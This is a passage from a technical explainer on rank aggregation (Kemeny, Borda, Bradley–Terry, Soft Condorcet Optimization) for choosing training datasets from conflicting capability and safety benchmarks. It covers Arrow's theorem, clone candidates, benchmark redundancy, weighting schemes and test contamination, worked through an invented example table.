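The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three candidates to about 479 million for 12 and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and probably none exists. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding only the winner is also NP-hard. The problem remains hard with as few as four voters, so using fewer benchmarks does not remove the difficulty.

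A developer with a dozen datasets can still find the exact answer almost instantly, because there is no need to check every order separately. The program finds the best order for each pair of datasets, then for each set of three, and so on. For any set *S*, it tries each member *x* in last place:

cost(*S*) = smallest value over *x* of [cost(*S* without *x*) + number of votes that rank *x* above the other members]

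The program has already stored the minimum disagreement for the smaller set, so it never recomputes the same partial order. Ranking 12 datasets requires checking 24,576 choices of a last-placed member, and ranking 20 requires checking about 10 million. As the number of datasets grows, training a separate model on each one would become too expensive long before this calculation did.

For larger problems, the developer can use integer programming, which finds the best set of yes-or-no decisions under given constraints. Let *v*(*i*, *k*) be the number of benchmarks that rank *i* above *k*, and let *x*(*i*, *k*) be 1 if the final ranking puts *i* above *k* and 0 otherwise. In a form equivalent to the one Young gives, the program minimises the sum of *v*(*k*, *i*) × *x*(*i*, *k*) over all ordered pairs, subject to

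*x*(*i*, *k*) + *x*(*k*, *i*) = 1

*x*(*i*, *k*) + *x*(*k*, *l*) + *x*(*l*, *i*) ≤ 2

The first constraint puts every pair in exactly one order, and the second rules out cycles. Standard software has solved some problems with 40 candidates in seconds, but others of the same size took too long to be practical.

Approximate methods are faster but can select the wrong dataset. The Borda order never has more than five times the minimum number of disagreements. This guarantee is weak, but the order usually does much better. In the invented table, it has eight disagreements and the minimum is seven. A simple greedy method can improve an order by swapping two neighbouring datasets whenever most benchmarks prefer the lower one. Here, one swap changes the Borda order B-A-C to A-B-C, the Kemeny ranking.

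Greedy swaps can also stop too early. In the weighted cycle, B-C-A has ten disagreements, but no swap of neighbours reduces the total because most of the weight favours B over C and C over A. A search that reaches this order stops there and misses A-B-C, which has eight. PGED, a method for selecting alignment data, also uses a greedy approximation, which is easier to justify for its large sets of comparisons than for a developer's short list of datasets.

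### Tied rankings

If the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking without ties, that ranking is the only Kemeny ranking, as *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* notes. Otherwise several rankings may share the lowest total.

Several rankings can tie for the lowest total even without a cycle. If the developer drops one capability benchmark from the invented table, A ties with B and with C at three benchmarks each, and B beats C by five to one. A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A then all have seven disagreements, so either A or B can come first. A program that returns only one ranking may put A first just because it checks the rankings in alphabetical order. The developer should ask for every ranking with the lowest total and report a tie if those rankings put different datasets first.

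### Uses on language benchmarks

Colombo and colleagues made an early proposal to use Kemeny's rule on language benchmarks, though they ranked systems rather than datasets. They described the Kemeny ranking as the ideal but approximated it with the Borda count, because computing it exactly is NP-hard in general. They also cited evidence that the Borda count was about ten times faster than other approximations.

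Borda count and mean score gave similar rankings on three collections of language tasks. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 systems on its successor SuperGLUE, and 0.82 for 15 systems on XTREME, which covers many languages. The same system came first under both methods on each collection, but the system that came third on XTREME by mean score came sixth by Borda count.

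These results are evidence about the Borda count, which can choose a different winner from Kemeny's rule, as it does in the invented table. The approximation was also unnecessary for XTREME, because the method above can rank 15 systems exactly in about 250,000 steps.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, developed an approximation for cases with many candidates or missing results. Their method gives each candidate a rating θ and ranks the candidates by rating. The Kemeny total is difficult to minimise gradually, because it changes only when two candidates swap places. The researchers replaced each yes-or-no disagreement with a smooth curve:

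loss = Σ *v*(*i*, *k*) × σ((θ_k − θ_i)/τ)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch index, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Each vote for *i* over *k* adds almost nothing if *i* has a much higher rating and almost 1 if *k* does. The temperature τ, which is unrelated to Kendall's τ, controls how sharply the curve rises between those values. A computer can then adjust the ratings in small steps that reduce the loss. For the invented table, the loss simplifies to

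7 + σ((θ_B − θ_A)/τ) + σ((θ_C − θ_A)/τ) + 5σ((θ_C − θ_B)/τ)

The 7 is the Kemeny minimum. The other terms approach zero as A moves far above B and B moves far above C. Raising A's rating reduces the loss whatever the other ratings are. The researchers proved that this holds for any Condorcet winner, so the best solution within a fixed range of ratings gives that winner the highest rating allowed. The Elo system does not guarantee this. But optimizing in small steps may not find the best solution, because the loss can have several local minima.

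To measure the error, they used PrefLib, a public archive of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. They calculated exact Kemeny rankings for 865 cases with at most ten candidates. For each number of candidates, the average distance from their method's ranking to the exact one was between 0 and 4.3% of the maximum. The average was largest for six candidates, where the two rankings disagreed on the order of about two-thirds of a pair out of 15. In cases with at most ten candidates and a Condorcet winner, the method ranked that winner first 94% to 100% of the time. An exact Kemeny ranking always puts the Condorcet winner first, so exact calculation is the better choice for a small number of datasets.

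The method is more useful when results are missing. In simulated tournaments with 20 players and four players per game, it came closer to the true order than Elo and several voting rules when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. The researchers also ranked 52,958 human players of the board game Diplomacy from about 28,000 games and tested the ranking on 3,000 other games. On average, the ranking disagreed with 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each seven-player game, compared with 8.34 for Elo. This small advantage is slightly overstated, because 8.10 was the lowest error on the test games during training and the error rose afterwards.

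### Testing against a known order

Real benchmarks rarely come with a correct ranking, so in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested Kemeny's rule on simulated benchmarks. They chose a true order for eight agents, used the Mallows model to generate rankings for 50 tasks, and calculated the exact Kemeny ranking from them. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of two noise levels.

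At φ = 0.3, the rule recovered the true order every time. At φ = 0.6, its average distance from the true order was 0.5% of the maximum, or about one wrong pair in every seven trials. In 822 of the 1,000 trials, the true order had the fewest possible disagreements. In the others, noise made some wrong order fit the tasks slightly better.

The test shows that 50 tasks are enough to recover one order if the Mallows model is true. It cannot show how the rule behaves when tasks measure different qualities, because the simulation gave every task the same true order.

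The study's main experiment compared ranking methods as results arrived gradually, with one task and two agents per round. At φ = 0.3, plain averaging had the smallest error over 10,000 rounds, 0.2% of the maximum distance. The error was 0.7% for Soft Condorcet Optimization and 1.0% for KemenyEl, which estimates a Kemeny ranking from sampled comparisons. The simulation favoured averaging because the agents' typical scores on every task came from the same range, 0 to 100.

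The order reversed on results from 57 Atari games. Averaging had an error of 26%, even after the researchers rescaled each game's scores by the min–max method, while Soft Condorcet Optimization had an error of 0.8%. But the agents had no known true order, so the researchers used the Kemeny ranking of the full results as the correct answer, which favours methods that try to minimise the same disagreements. The rankings for 15 of the games differed from the Kemeny ranking on at least eight of 28 pairs of agents, so the consensus fitted a sizeable minority of games poorly.

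### A Kemeny loss for reward models

Developers also combine conflicting judgments when they train a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose a "Soft Kemeny" loss instead. For a comparison between two answers, it is

σ(−*y*Δ/τ)

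where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. This is the same smooth count of disagreements as in Soft Condorcet Optimization. The researchers prove that as τ approaches zero, the average loss approaches the share of comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. The best solutions then approach a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest equivalent that the reward model can represent.

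The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a reward model becomes more confident in a wrong order, while the Soft Kemeny loss never exceeds 1. This limit stops a few badly wrong comparisons from dominating training. But the Soft Kemeny loss also hardly changes when the model is very confident and wrong, so training may be slow to correct such errors.

An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, with one adjustable score for each. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the exact Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did. When they mixed groups with different preferences, soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first if there was one, while the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to.

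However, the Bradley–Terry loss also did badly when the simulated preferences followed a single consistent order. In theory, it should recover that order if the preferences come from fixed utilities and every pair appears equally often. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers generated the comparisons or trained the scores, rather than from the difference between the two rules.

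## Adding or removing a candidate dataset

Developers often train several versions of one dataset, for example with different filters or different shares of refusal data, and compare them all with the alternatives. Suppose the developer adds dataset D, a weaker variant of A, to the invented table. D scores 72 on each capability benchmark, 68 on both harmful-request refusal and benign-request compliance, and 45 on jailbreak resistance. A beats D on all seven benchmarks, so the developer has no reason to choose D, but adding it changes which dataset wins the Borda count.

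| Candidate dataset | Borda count without D | Points from beating D | Borda count with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | – | – | 8 |

The winner changes from B to A, although the benchmark scores of A, B and C stay the same. On any benchmark, one dataset's Borda lead over another is one point plus one for each dataset that ranks between them. D ranks between A and B on the four capability benchmarks, which raises A's lead on each from one point to two. D ranks below both on the safety benchmarks, so B's lead over A does not grow.

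Adding D also reverses the Bradley–Terry model's ranking of A and B, because on a complete table the model ranks candidates by total wins. B led A by 0.20 in log-strength before D was added and trails by 0.48 afterwards. The fitted chance that A beats B rises from 45% to 62%.

Kemeny aggregation keeps A first. A beats B and C by 4 to 3 as before and beats D by 7 to 0. But D also beats B and C by 4 to 3, so the Kemeny ranking is A-D-B-C. A developer who wanted a shortlist of two would get A and D, which is a worse version of A.

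With enough variants, even C can win the Borda count. Each variant that ranks directly below C on every benchmark gives C seven points, B six and A four. With six such variants, C leads B by 46 to 45. The same method works for any dataset that is not dominated. A developer who enters many versions of a favourite recipe can therefore determine which dataset wins, even if they only meant to be thorough.

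### Arrow's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two candidates depend only on how each benchmark ranks those two. Strictly, the condition compares two sets of rankings of the same candidates, whereas adding dataset D changes the set of candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), this difference has caused a long dispute. The economist Kenneth Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, but a death changes which candidates are available and need not change anyone's preferences.

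In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) connects the two cases by treating an absent candidate as one that every voter ranks last. If D came last on every benchmark, the Borda totals would be 15 for A, 16 for B and 11 for C, so B would still win. If D then moved above B and C on the four capability benchmarks, B and C would each lose four points and A would win. The order of A and B is the same on every benchmark in both cases, so the Borda count also violates the strict form of Arrow's condition.

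Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no ordinal rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every benchmark ranks A above B, the result does too.
- Nondictatorship: no single benchmark always gets its order of every pair into the result.
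- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Majority comparison fails the second condition, and the Borda count and Kemeny aggregation fail the fifth. Ranking datasets by their coding scores alone fails only the fourth.

The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. Suppose one group of benchmarks ranks A above B, all the others rank B above A, and the result puts A above B. By independence, the result must put A above B whenever the benchmarks split this way on that pair. Now suppose the group ranks the datasets A-B-C and every other benchmark ranks B above both A and C. The result must put A above B because the split is the same, and B above C because all benchmarks agree, so it must put A above C. The other benchmarks could have ranked A and C either way, so the group alone decides that pair. Repeating this step with other pairs shows that the group decides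 all of them.

By the Pareto condition, all the benchmarks together decide every pair of datasets. We can split this group into two parts and suppose that the first ranks the datasets A-B-C, the second B-C-A, and any benchmarks outside the group C-A-B. The whole group ranks B above C, so the result does too. If the result also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against all other benchmarks. Otherwise C is at least level with A, so the result ranks B above A and agrees with the second part against all other benchmarks. In either case, a smaller group decides every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one benchmark, which is the dictator.

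The proof relies on a pattern of rankings that can produce a majority cycle. Restrictions on the rankings that rule out cycles, such as single-peakedness, can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion.

### What score sizes change

Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to add the strength of one person's preferences to that of another's. A developer who accepts a fixed conversion between benchmarks can average the scores, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. The difference between two datasets' raw means depends only on their own scores. Adding D, whose mean is 67.0, leaves the other means unchanged, and C still wins.

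Using score sizes does not by itself prevent the addition or removal of a candidate from changing how the others rank, however. Rescaling against random guessing or fixed reference models prevents this, but min–max rescaling across the candidates does not. When the developer applied min–max rescaling and averaged within the capability and safety categories first, B beat A by 0.54 to 0.50. Adding D sets new lowest scores on all three safety benchmarks, which raises A's rescaled safety average from 0 to 0.15. A then beats B by 0.57 to 0.56.

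### How often leaderboards flip

Rofin and colleagues tested this on leaderboards of language systems. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. Over 50 repetitions on GLUE's 30 systems, the Borda order changed about 8.0 times per run. The order under the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by majority wins minus majority losses, changed 2.8 times, and the order by mean score never changed. On SuperGLUE's 22 systems, the figures were 5.4 for Borda, 0.9 for Copeland and zero for the mean.

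Zhang and Hardt then asked whether this instability is the price of having varied benchmarks. They measured diversity, meaning how much the tasks disagree about the models, with a reversed form of Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

*W* = 1 − 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

Here *m* is the number of tasks, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. *W* is 0 when all tasks give the same ranking and close to 1 when their rankings are unrelated. In the invented table, the rank totals are 13 for A, 12 for B and 17 for C, so *S* is 14 and *W* is 0.86.

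Researchers measured how sensitive win-rate leaderboards are to added models. They took the top 20% of models and searched the other 80% for the additions that would most disrupt the order of the top group. They recorded the share of model pairs that changed order and the largest move by any one model, as a share of the longest possible move. On more than half of the 11 leaderboards, some model could move at least half the length of the list. More diverse leaderboards tended to be more sensitive, with correlations of 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50 for the largest move.

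Adding models does not affect rankings on the seven leaderboards that use averages, so the researchers tested a different "irrelevant" change by calculating what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers in each task. This shrinks the score gaps on a task without changing its ranking. The correlations were stronger, at 0.96 and 0.77. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and label noise could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and noise could reverse 11% of its pairs, though one model could still move 72% of the way along the list.

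These figures describe the worst changes a search could find, so they do not show how often an ordinary addition causes trouble. The label-noise results concern how much each benchmark counts, a separate problem from the choice of candidates. A developer can still take the main result as a warning, because safety and capability benchmarks are useful together precisely when they disagree.

For each of the 57 MMLU subjects in HELM, *Beyond Arrow* ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. Adding one more model reversed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 subjects.

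On high-school world history, the added model was a Llama-2 model, less accurate than the original 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed and GPT-3.5 kept its place. Claude fell from third to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, while the top two did not change. A subject was counted if even one of the 105 pairs among the 15 models reversed, so the figure of 44 does not mean that the winner usually changes. The candidates were finished models, and nobody appears to have run the same count on training datasets.

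Win rates are harder to inflate by training on test tasks, which partly offsets this weakness. Gordienko and colleagues calculated what share of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring the model to the top of the leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 92% under the mean win rate, 54% under the arithmetic mean and 50% under pairwise majority. On MMLU it was 78% under the mean win rate and 28% under the arithmetic mean. A candidate dataset that contains leaked test questions would get a similar boost. Its inflated score could dominate an average, but a win rate counts at most one win over each rival per benchmark, however large the margin. The study kept the rival models fixed, so it did not test whether entering extra candidates gives an advantage.

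### Kemeny's weaker guarantee

Kemeny aggregation satisfies a weaker condition, local independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some datasets occupy neighbouring places in a Kemeny ranking, their order remains a Kemeny ranking when the developer drops all the others. Otherwise, the developer could reorder them within the full ranking and reduce its total disagreements, which a Kemeny ranking already minimises, because their comparisons with the other datasets would stay the same. The developer can therefore drop datasets from the bottom of the ranking without having to change the winner.

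The guarantee does not cover a dataset ranked in the middle. In the earlier weighted cycle, where capability counted for more than either other vote, the Kemeny ranking was A-B-C. If the developer removes B, C beats A by 4 to 3.

A Condorcet winner is safer because it stays first unless a new dataset beats it by a majority. This is why adding D to the original table could not displace A.

### Near-duplicate candidates

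Social choice theorists call candidates clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them. A and D are clones, although D is clearly worse. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that adding a clone should ideally never change the outcome, a property called independence of clones.

Kemeny aggregation also lacks this property, and extra variants can hurt the dataset they resemble. Suppose the developer adds three variants of A to the weighted cycle, each directly below A in every vote. Ranking A and its variants above C contradicts four majorities, each with a margin of 1, for a total of 4. Ranking C first contradicts only B's win over C, which has a margin of 3, so C wins. Under the Borda count, the same variants would help A.

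Ranked Pairs avoids this by accepting majority verdicts from the widest margin to the narrowest and skipping any that would complete a cycle. In this example, it skips C's narrow wins and keeps A first, with or without the variants. Lanctot and colleagues note that a clone cannot change the top candidate under this rule. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves a related result for a rule that gives each candidate a probability of selection. Under that rule, cloning one candidate leaves the other candidates' probabilities unchanged.

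Another approach is to give similar candidates less weight. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* on reward models, where the candidates are answers. They trained the models on descriptions of Paris, using simulated judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the highest average reward at first, but art did after they added near-duplicate answers. When they divided the weight between similar answers, the rewards were almost the same with and without the near-duplicates.

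Dividing the weight between A and D does not fix the problem. If each counts as half a rival, A has 8 + 3.5 = 11.5 weighted wins and B has 9. A gains the 3.5 because it beats D on every benchmark, and a one-point lead counts as a full win. Procaccia and colleagues assume instead that near-duplicates are about equally good, so each should win about half of the comparisons between them. The developer would also have to ignore the comparisons between A and D, which restores the original result of 9 for B and 8 for A.

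Even exact copies of a candidate can help it, because each copy's score has its own random error. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated model rankings using data from Arena, formerly LMArena. Submitting one extra copy and counting the better result moved some models up seven or more places. The same selection effect can favour a recipe with many training runs, even when the developer uses a plain average of benchmark scores.

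The proposed remedy requires each company to rank its own models. Each model's final score is then the lowest of its own estimated score and those of the models its company ranked above it. If a company submits two copies of a model, the copy it ranks second can't score higher than the first, so a lucky result for the second copy doesn't help the company.

### What a third candidate can reveal

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because a third candidate's place in a voter's ranking can indicate how strongly the voter prefers one of the other two. If a voter ranks *z* between *x* and *y*, the gap between *x* and *y* is probably larger than if *z* were above or below both. This is because, if three different values are assigned to the candidates at random, the gap between the highest and lowest is always larger than the gap between either of them and the middle one.

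Maskin therefore proposes a modified condition that lets the order of two candidates also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several milder ones, such as treating all voters and all candidates alike.

In the original invented table, C gives the right clue about which leads are larger. It comes between B and A on both request benchmarks, where B leads by ten points, but not on the capability benchmarks, where A leads by only two. However, D makes A's two-point leads look large, because it comes between A and B on the capability benchmarks. The argument assumes that, before seeing the rankings, we have no reason to expect any candidate's value to be closer to one rival's than another's. D breaks this assumption because the developer made it as a variant of A.

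Maskin's argument also depends on the difficulty of measuring how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. A developer has benchmark scores, which can show that dataset A leads by two points on one benchmark and dataset B leads by ten on another. Those points may not be comparable across benchmarks, but they are usually better evidence of the size of a lead than where an unrelated dataset ranks.

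### Choosing and checking the pool

The simplest precaution is to settle the list of candidate datasets before seeing any scores. This stops the developer from adding variants until their favourite wins, but the list may still be unbalanced.

Allowing one entry per recipe deals with that more directly. The developer can name the entry in advance, or compare the recipe's variants first and enter only the best. In the second case, each recipe should have the same number of variants, and the developer should retrain and retest the chosen ones, since a recipe with more attempts has more chances of a lucky result. Deciding what counts as one recipe takes judgement. Mixtures with 10% and 12% refusal data probably belong together, while mixtures with 10% and 60% may be different enough for separate entries.

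Removing dominated datasets would exclude D but would not fully solve the problem. If D scored 74 on coding instead of 72, it would no longer be dominated, and A would still win the Borda count by 14 to 12.

The developer should also repeat the calculation with each candidate left out in turn, which requires no new training. The next table shows the results for the four datasets.

| Dataset left out | Borda count and Bradley–Terry | Kemeny | Raw mean |
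|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | C |
| A | B | D | C |
| B | A | A | C |
| C | A | A | B |
| D | B | A | C |

Removing the winner always produces a new one, so only the rows that remove a losing dataset are useful. Removing D changes the Borda winner from A to B, but removing a loser never changes the winner under the other two rules in this example. When a loser does affect the result, the developer should compare the leading datasets directly, which here means deciding whether two points on each of four capability benchmarks matter more than ten points on each of three safety benchmarks.

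Leaving out one dataset at a time can miss the problem if a recipe has several variants. Suppose the developer adds E, which ranks directly below D on every benchmark. A then leads B by 22 to 15 in the Borda count, and still leads by 15 to 12 if the developer drops either D or E. B wins only if the developer drops both, so the developer should also repeat the calculation with all the extra variants of each recipe removed together.

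## Adding, removing or weighting benchmarks

Adding or removing a benchmark can change which of two datasets wins a majority vote, though adding or removing other candidate datasets cannot. In the original invented table, A does better on the four capability benchmarks and B on the three safety benchmarks, so A wins. If capability, request handling and jailbreak resistance get one vote each instead, B wins.

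The next table applies three rules to these and other selections of benchmarks. The extra capability benchmarks repeat the scores of the existing four.

| Benchmarks in the table | Majority | Borda count | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seven | A | B | C |
| Two more for capability | A | A | C |
| Two fewer for capability | B | B | C |
| No jailbreak resistance | A | A and B tie | B |
| One vote for each of the three groups | B | B | C |

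C usually has the highest raw mean, but enough capability benchmarks would outweigh even its lead on jailbreak resistance. With 20 of them, A totals 1,650 points and C totals 1,648. A laboratory that runs dozens of capability benchmarks and a few safety ones can end up giving capability more weight without anyone deciding that it matters more.

### How far safety benchmarks overlap

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives detailed evidence on which safety benchmarks measure the same thing. The researchers collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions. For each of the eight benchmarks, they applied the Epoch index's logistic formula to individual questions. This gives each model an ability and each question a discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The researchers found three factors behind these abilities and chose the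 factors' names after seeing which benchmarks belonged to each.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | The model refuses more requests, including harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | The model avoids common falsehoods and does well on a set of harmful requests |
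| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | The model does well on another set of harmful requests and on health questions |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so including both nearly doubles the weight of one quality. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm.

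The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that search the answers for set phrases. The researchers consider two factors well established and the third less certain.

An equal average of the eight therefore counts strictness three times and subtracts it once. A dataset that makes a model refuse more of everything can raise the average. The developer could instead give HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB the combined weight of one benchmark, but OR-Bench-Hard should be weighted separately. Sha and Zhao (2026) prove in *BenchScope* that if two standardised scores have correlation ρ, no sum of them with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. At ρ = −0.7 the limit is 0.39, so the combined score would be a poor guide to either quality.

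Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores removed the conflict, raising the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. But the combined score then measures strictness and rewards over-refusal, which few developers want. Separate columns for harmful and harmless requests are safer. The invented table can merge these two columns into "request handling" only because its three datasets rank in the same order on both.

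*SSP-Bench* (2026) shows that averaging different kinds of safety tests can rank models poorly. It compared a ranking of models on newly generated attacks with a ranking by their average score on nine varied safety tests, and found almost no agreement (Kendall's τ = −0.016). When the average included only the tests of refusing harmful requests, τ was 0.670.

Benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails, appear to overlap much less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four such benchmarks and found an agreement of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. Merging them would hide real differences.

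Twelve models are a small sample for judging whether two benchmarks overlap, and three datasets are a much smaller one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. With only three datasets, two unrelated benchmarks will produce the same ranking one time in six by chance. A developer therefore needs results from many other models to judge overlap.

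Even large collections give unstable estimates for individual questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. In the safety study, the 25 AdvBench questions that looked most informative in one half of the models kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%.

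### Grouping by results instead of names

Sha and Zhao estimate how many separate qualities a set of benchmarks measures with the effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σ σ_*i*²)² / Σ σ_*i*⁴

Each σ_*i*² is the amount of variation between models along one independent direction. ED is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and *k* if *k* directions share it equally. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard had an ED of only 1.7 across 4,576 models. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96.

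Removing MMLU-Pro left the ED almost unchanged but dropped the leading model to fourth place, so a benchmark that adds almost no information can still change which model ranks first when scores are close. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of draws, or in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal.

The names of benchmarks and their categories don't reliably show which ones are redundant. A function-calling test with 20 categories behaved as if it had seven, and the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro ranked models almost identically. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 models on ten categories of harm. Different benchmarks for the same harm agreed more than a single benchmark's results did across different harms in only four categories. The choice of benchmark and scoring method moved the middle-ranked models most, while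 the safest and least safe stayed fairly stable.

Some benchmarks need to be split because a single overall score mixes measures of different things. The research institute Ai2 reports that in WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts mostly track safety, while scores on the harmless prompts track general reasoning.

Correlations also depend on which models are in the collection. MATH, a set of competition problems, and the reasoning test MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard but at −0.64 among 188 well-known models. Much of the agreement across the whole leaderboard came from differences in size, because larger models tend to do better on everything. Models trained on the candidate datasets all start from the same base model, so they don't differ in size, and two benchmarks that agree on a leaderboard may conflict in the developer's table. The best check would be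 to measure the correlation across earlier training runs from the same base.

### Choosing a representative subset

A developer who cannot run every benchmark on every candidate needs a smaller set. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues define when such a set still represents the full one, given a chosen group size *g*. If *k* benchmarks in the full set rank a candidate in the top *r*, then at least *k*/*g* of the benchmarks in the smaller set, rounded down, must also rank it in the top *r*. This must hold for every candidate and every *r*.

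With *g* = 2 in the invented table, A comes first on four benchmarks, so it must come first on at least two of the chosen ones. B comes first on two, so it must come first on at least one. Choosing two capability benchmarks and one request-handling benchmark satisfies these and all the other conditions.

A simple algorithm finds such sets. For each candidate, it sorts the benchmarks by how high they rank that candidate, highest first, and divides the sorted list into batches of *g*. It then repeatedly picks the benchmark that appears in the most batches that don't yet contain a chosen benchmark. With *m* benchmarks and *n* candidates, the set it finds contains at most roughly (*m*/*g*) × log *n* benchmarks. On results for 120 models on 141 BIG-bench tasks, it found a smaller set than the official 24-task "Lite" version, with a stronger guarantee of representation.

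The guarantee only prevents under-representation. The researchers' second condition also limits over-representation. It requires the share of benchmarks that rank a candidate in the top *r* to change by at most ε, so every candidate's mean win rate also changes by at most ε. The winner can still change if the leading candidates' mean win rates differ by less than ε.

Neither condition guarantees that the subset will include a rare but important test. The three-benchmark set above omits jailbreak resistance, because C comes first on only one benchmark and one is less than *g*. With that set, A still wins under majority comparison, but B replaces C as the winner under the raw mean. Making jailbreak resistance its own category would not help, since the share of a category with one benchmark also rounds down to zero. The developer would have to keep that test by hand and let the algorithm choose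 the rest. Procaccia and colleagues also warn that if the full set over-represents some type of benchmark, the subset will too.

### Weights calculated from the scores

Some methods set weights by formula. One of them, CRITIC, favours benchmarks that separate the candidates widely and disagree with the other benchmarks:

weight of *j* ∝ SD_*j* × Σ_*k* (1 − *r_jk*)

SD is the standard deviation after min–max rescaling, and *r_jk* is the correlation between benchmarks *j* and *k*. In the invented table, equal weights give capability 57% of the total, request handling 29% and jailbreak resistance 14%. CRITIC changes these to 47%, 36% and 17%, because the four capability benchmarks duplicate one another. Capability no longer has most of the weight, and B replaces A as the Condorcet winner.

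However, the formula does not measure whether a benchmark matters. A benchmark with random scores would disagree with all the others and receive a large weight.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) tests how much such choices matter, though it ranks text-embedding models rather than training datasets. It uses 15 schemes, each pairing one of five ranking methods with one of three weighting methods. The ranking methods include weighted sums, distance from an ideal result and weighted pairwise comparisons. The weighting methods are equal weights, CRITIC, and weighting each benchmark by how much its removal changes the results.

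They also varied the benchmarks. Within each type of task, they grouped benchmarks with correlations above 0.9 and drew one at random from each group. The nine English benchmarks for clustering texts by topic fell into four groups, one of which contained five.

The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with the public leaderboard for classification tasks, but only 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering. The model llama-embed-nemotron-8b was among the most consistent members of the top ten in all five languages studied. First place was much less stable, and even the models that most consistently ranked first did so in only about two of the nine types of task. Agreement about the top ten is therefore of limited use to a developer who will keep only one dataset.

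*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) instead bases weights on written descriptions of the benchmarks. This avoids estimating correlations from a few candidates, but descriptions can mislead in the same way as names. The paper also examines how missing scores change each model's effective weights. For example, if C has no result for one safety benchmark, capability counts for more in C's average than in A's.

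### Datasets that resemble the tests

A candidate dataset can score highest because it resembles the benchmarks. It may contain leaked test questions, or thousands of exercises in the same format as a coding benchmark. A search for copied questions would catch the leaked questions but not the exercises. In either case, the score overstates how well a model trained on the dataset will do on other work.

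Gordienko and colleagues found that the mean win rate resists training on test questions far better than the arithmetic mean does. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median score offers no more protection than the arithmetic mean, because a typical model needs to train on only half of the tasks to top a ranking by median. To top a ranking by arithmetic mean using the fewest tasks, a model would train first on the tasks where it has the most room to improve, adding more until the gains cover its deficit.

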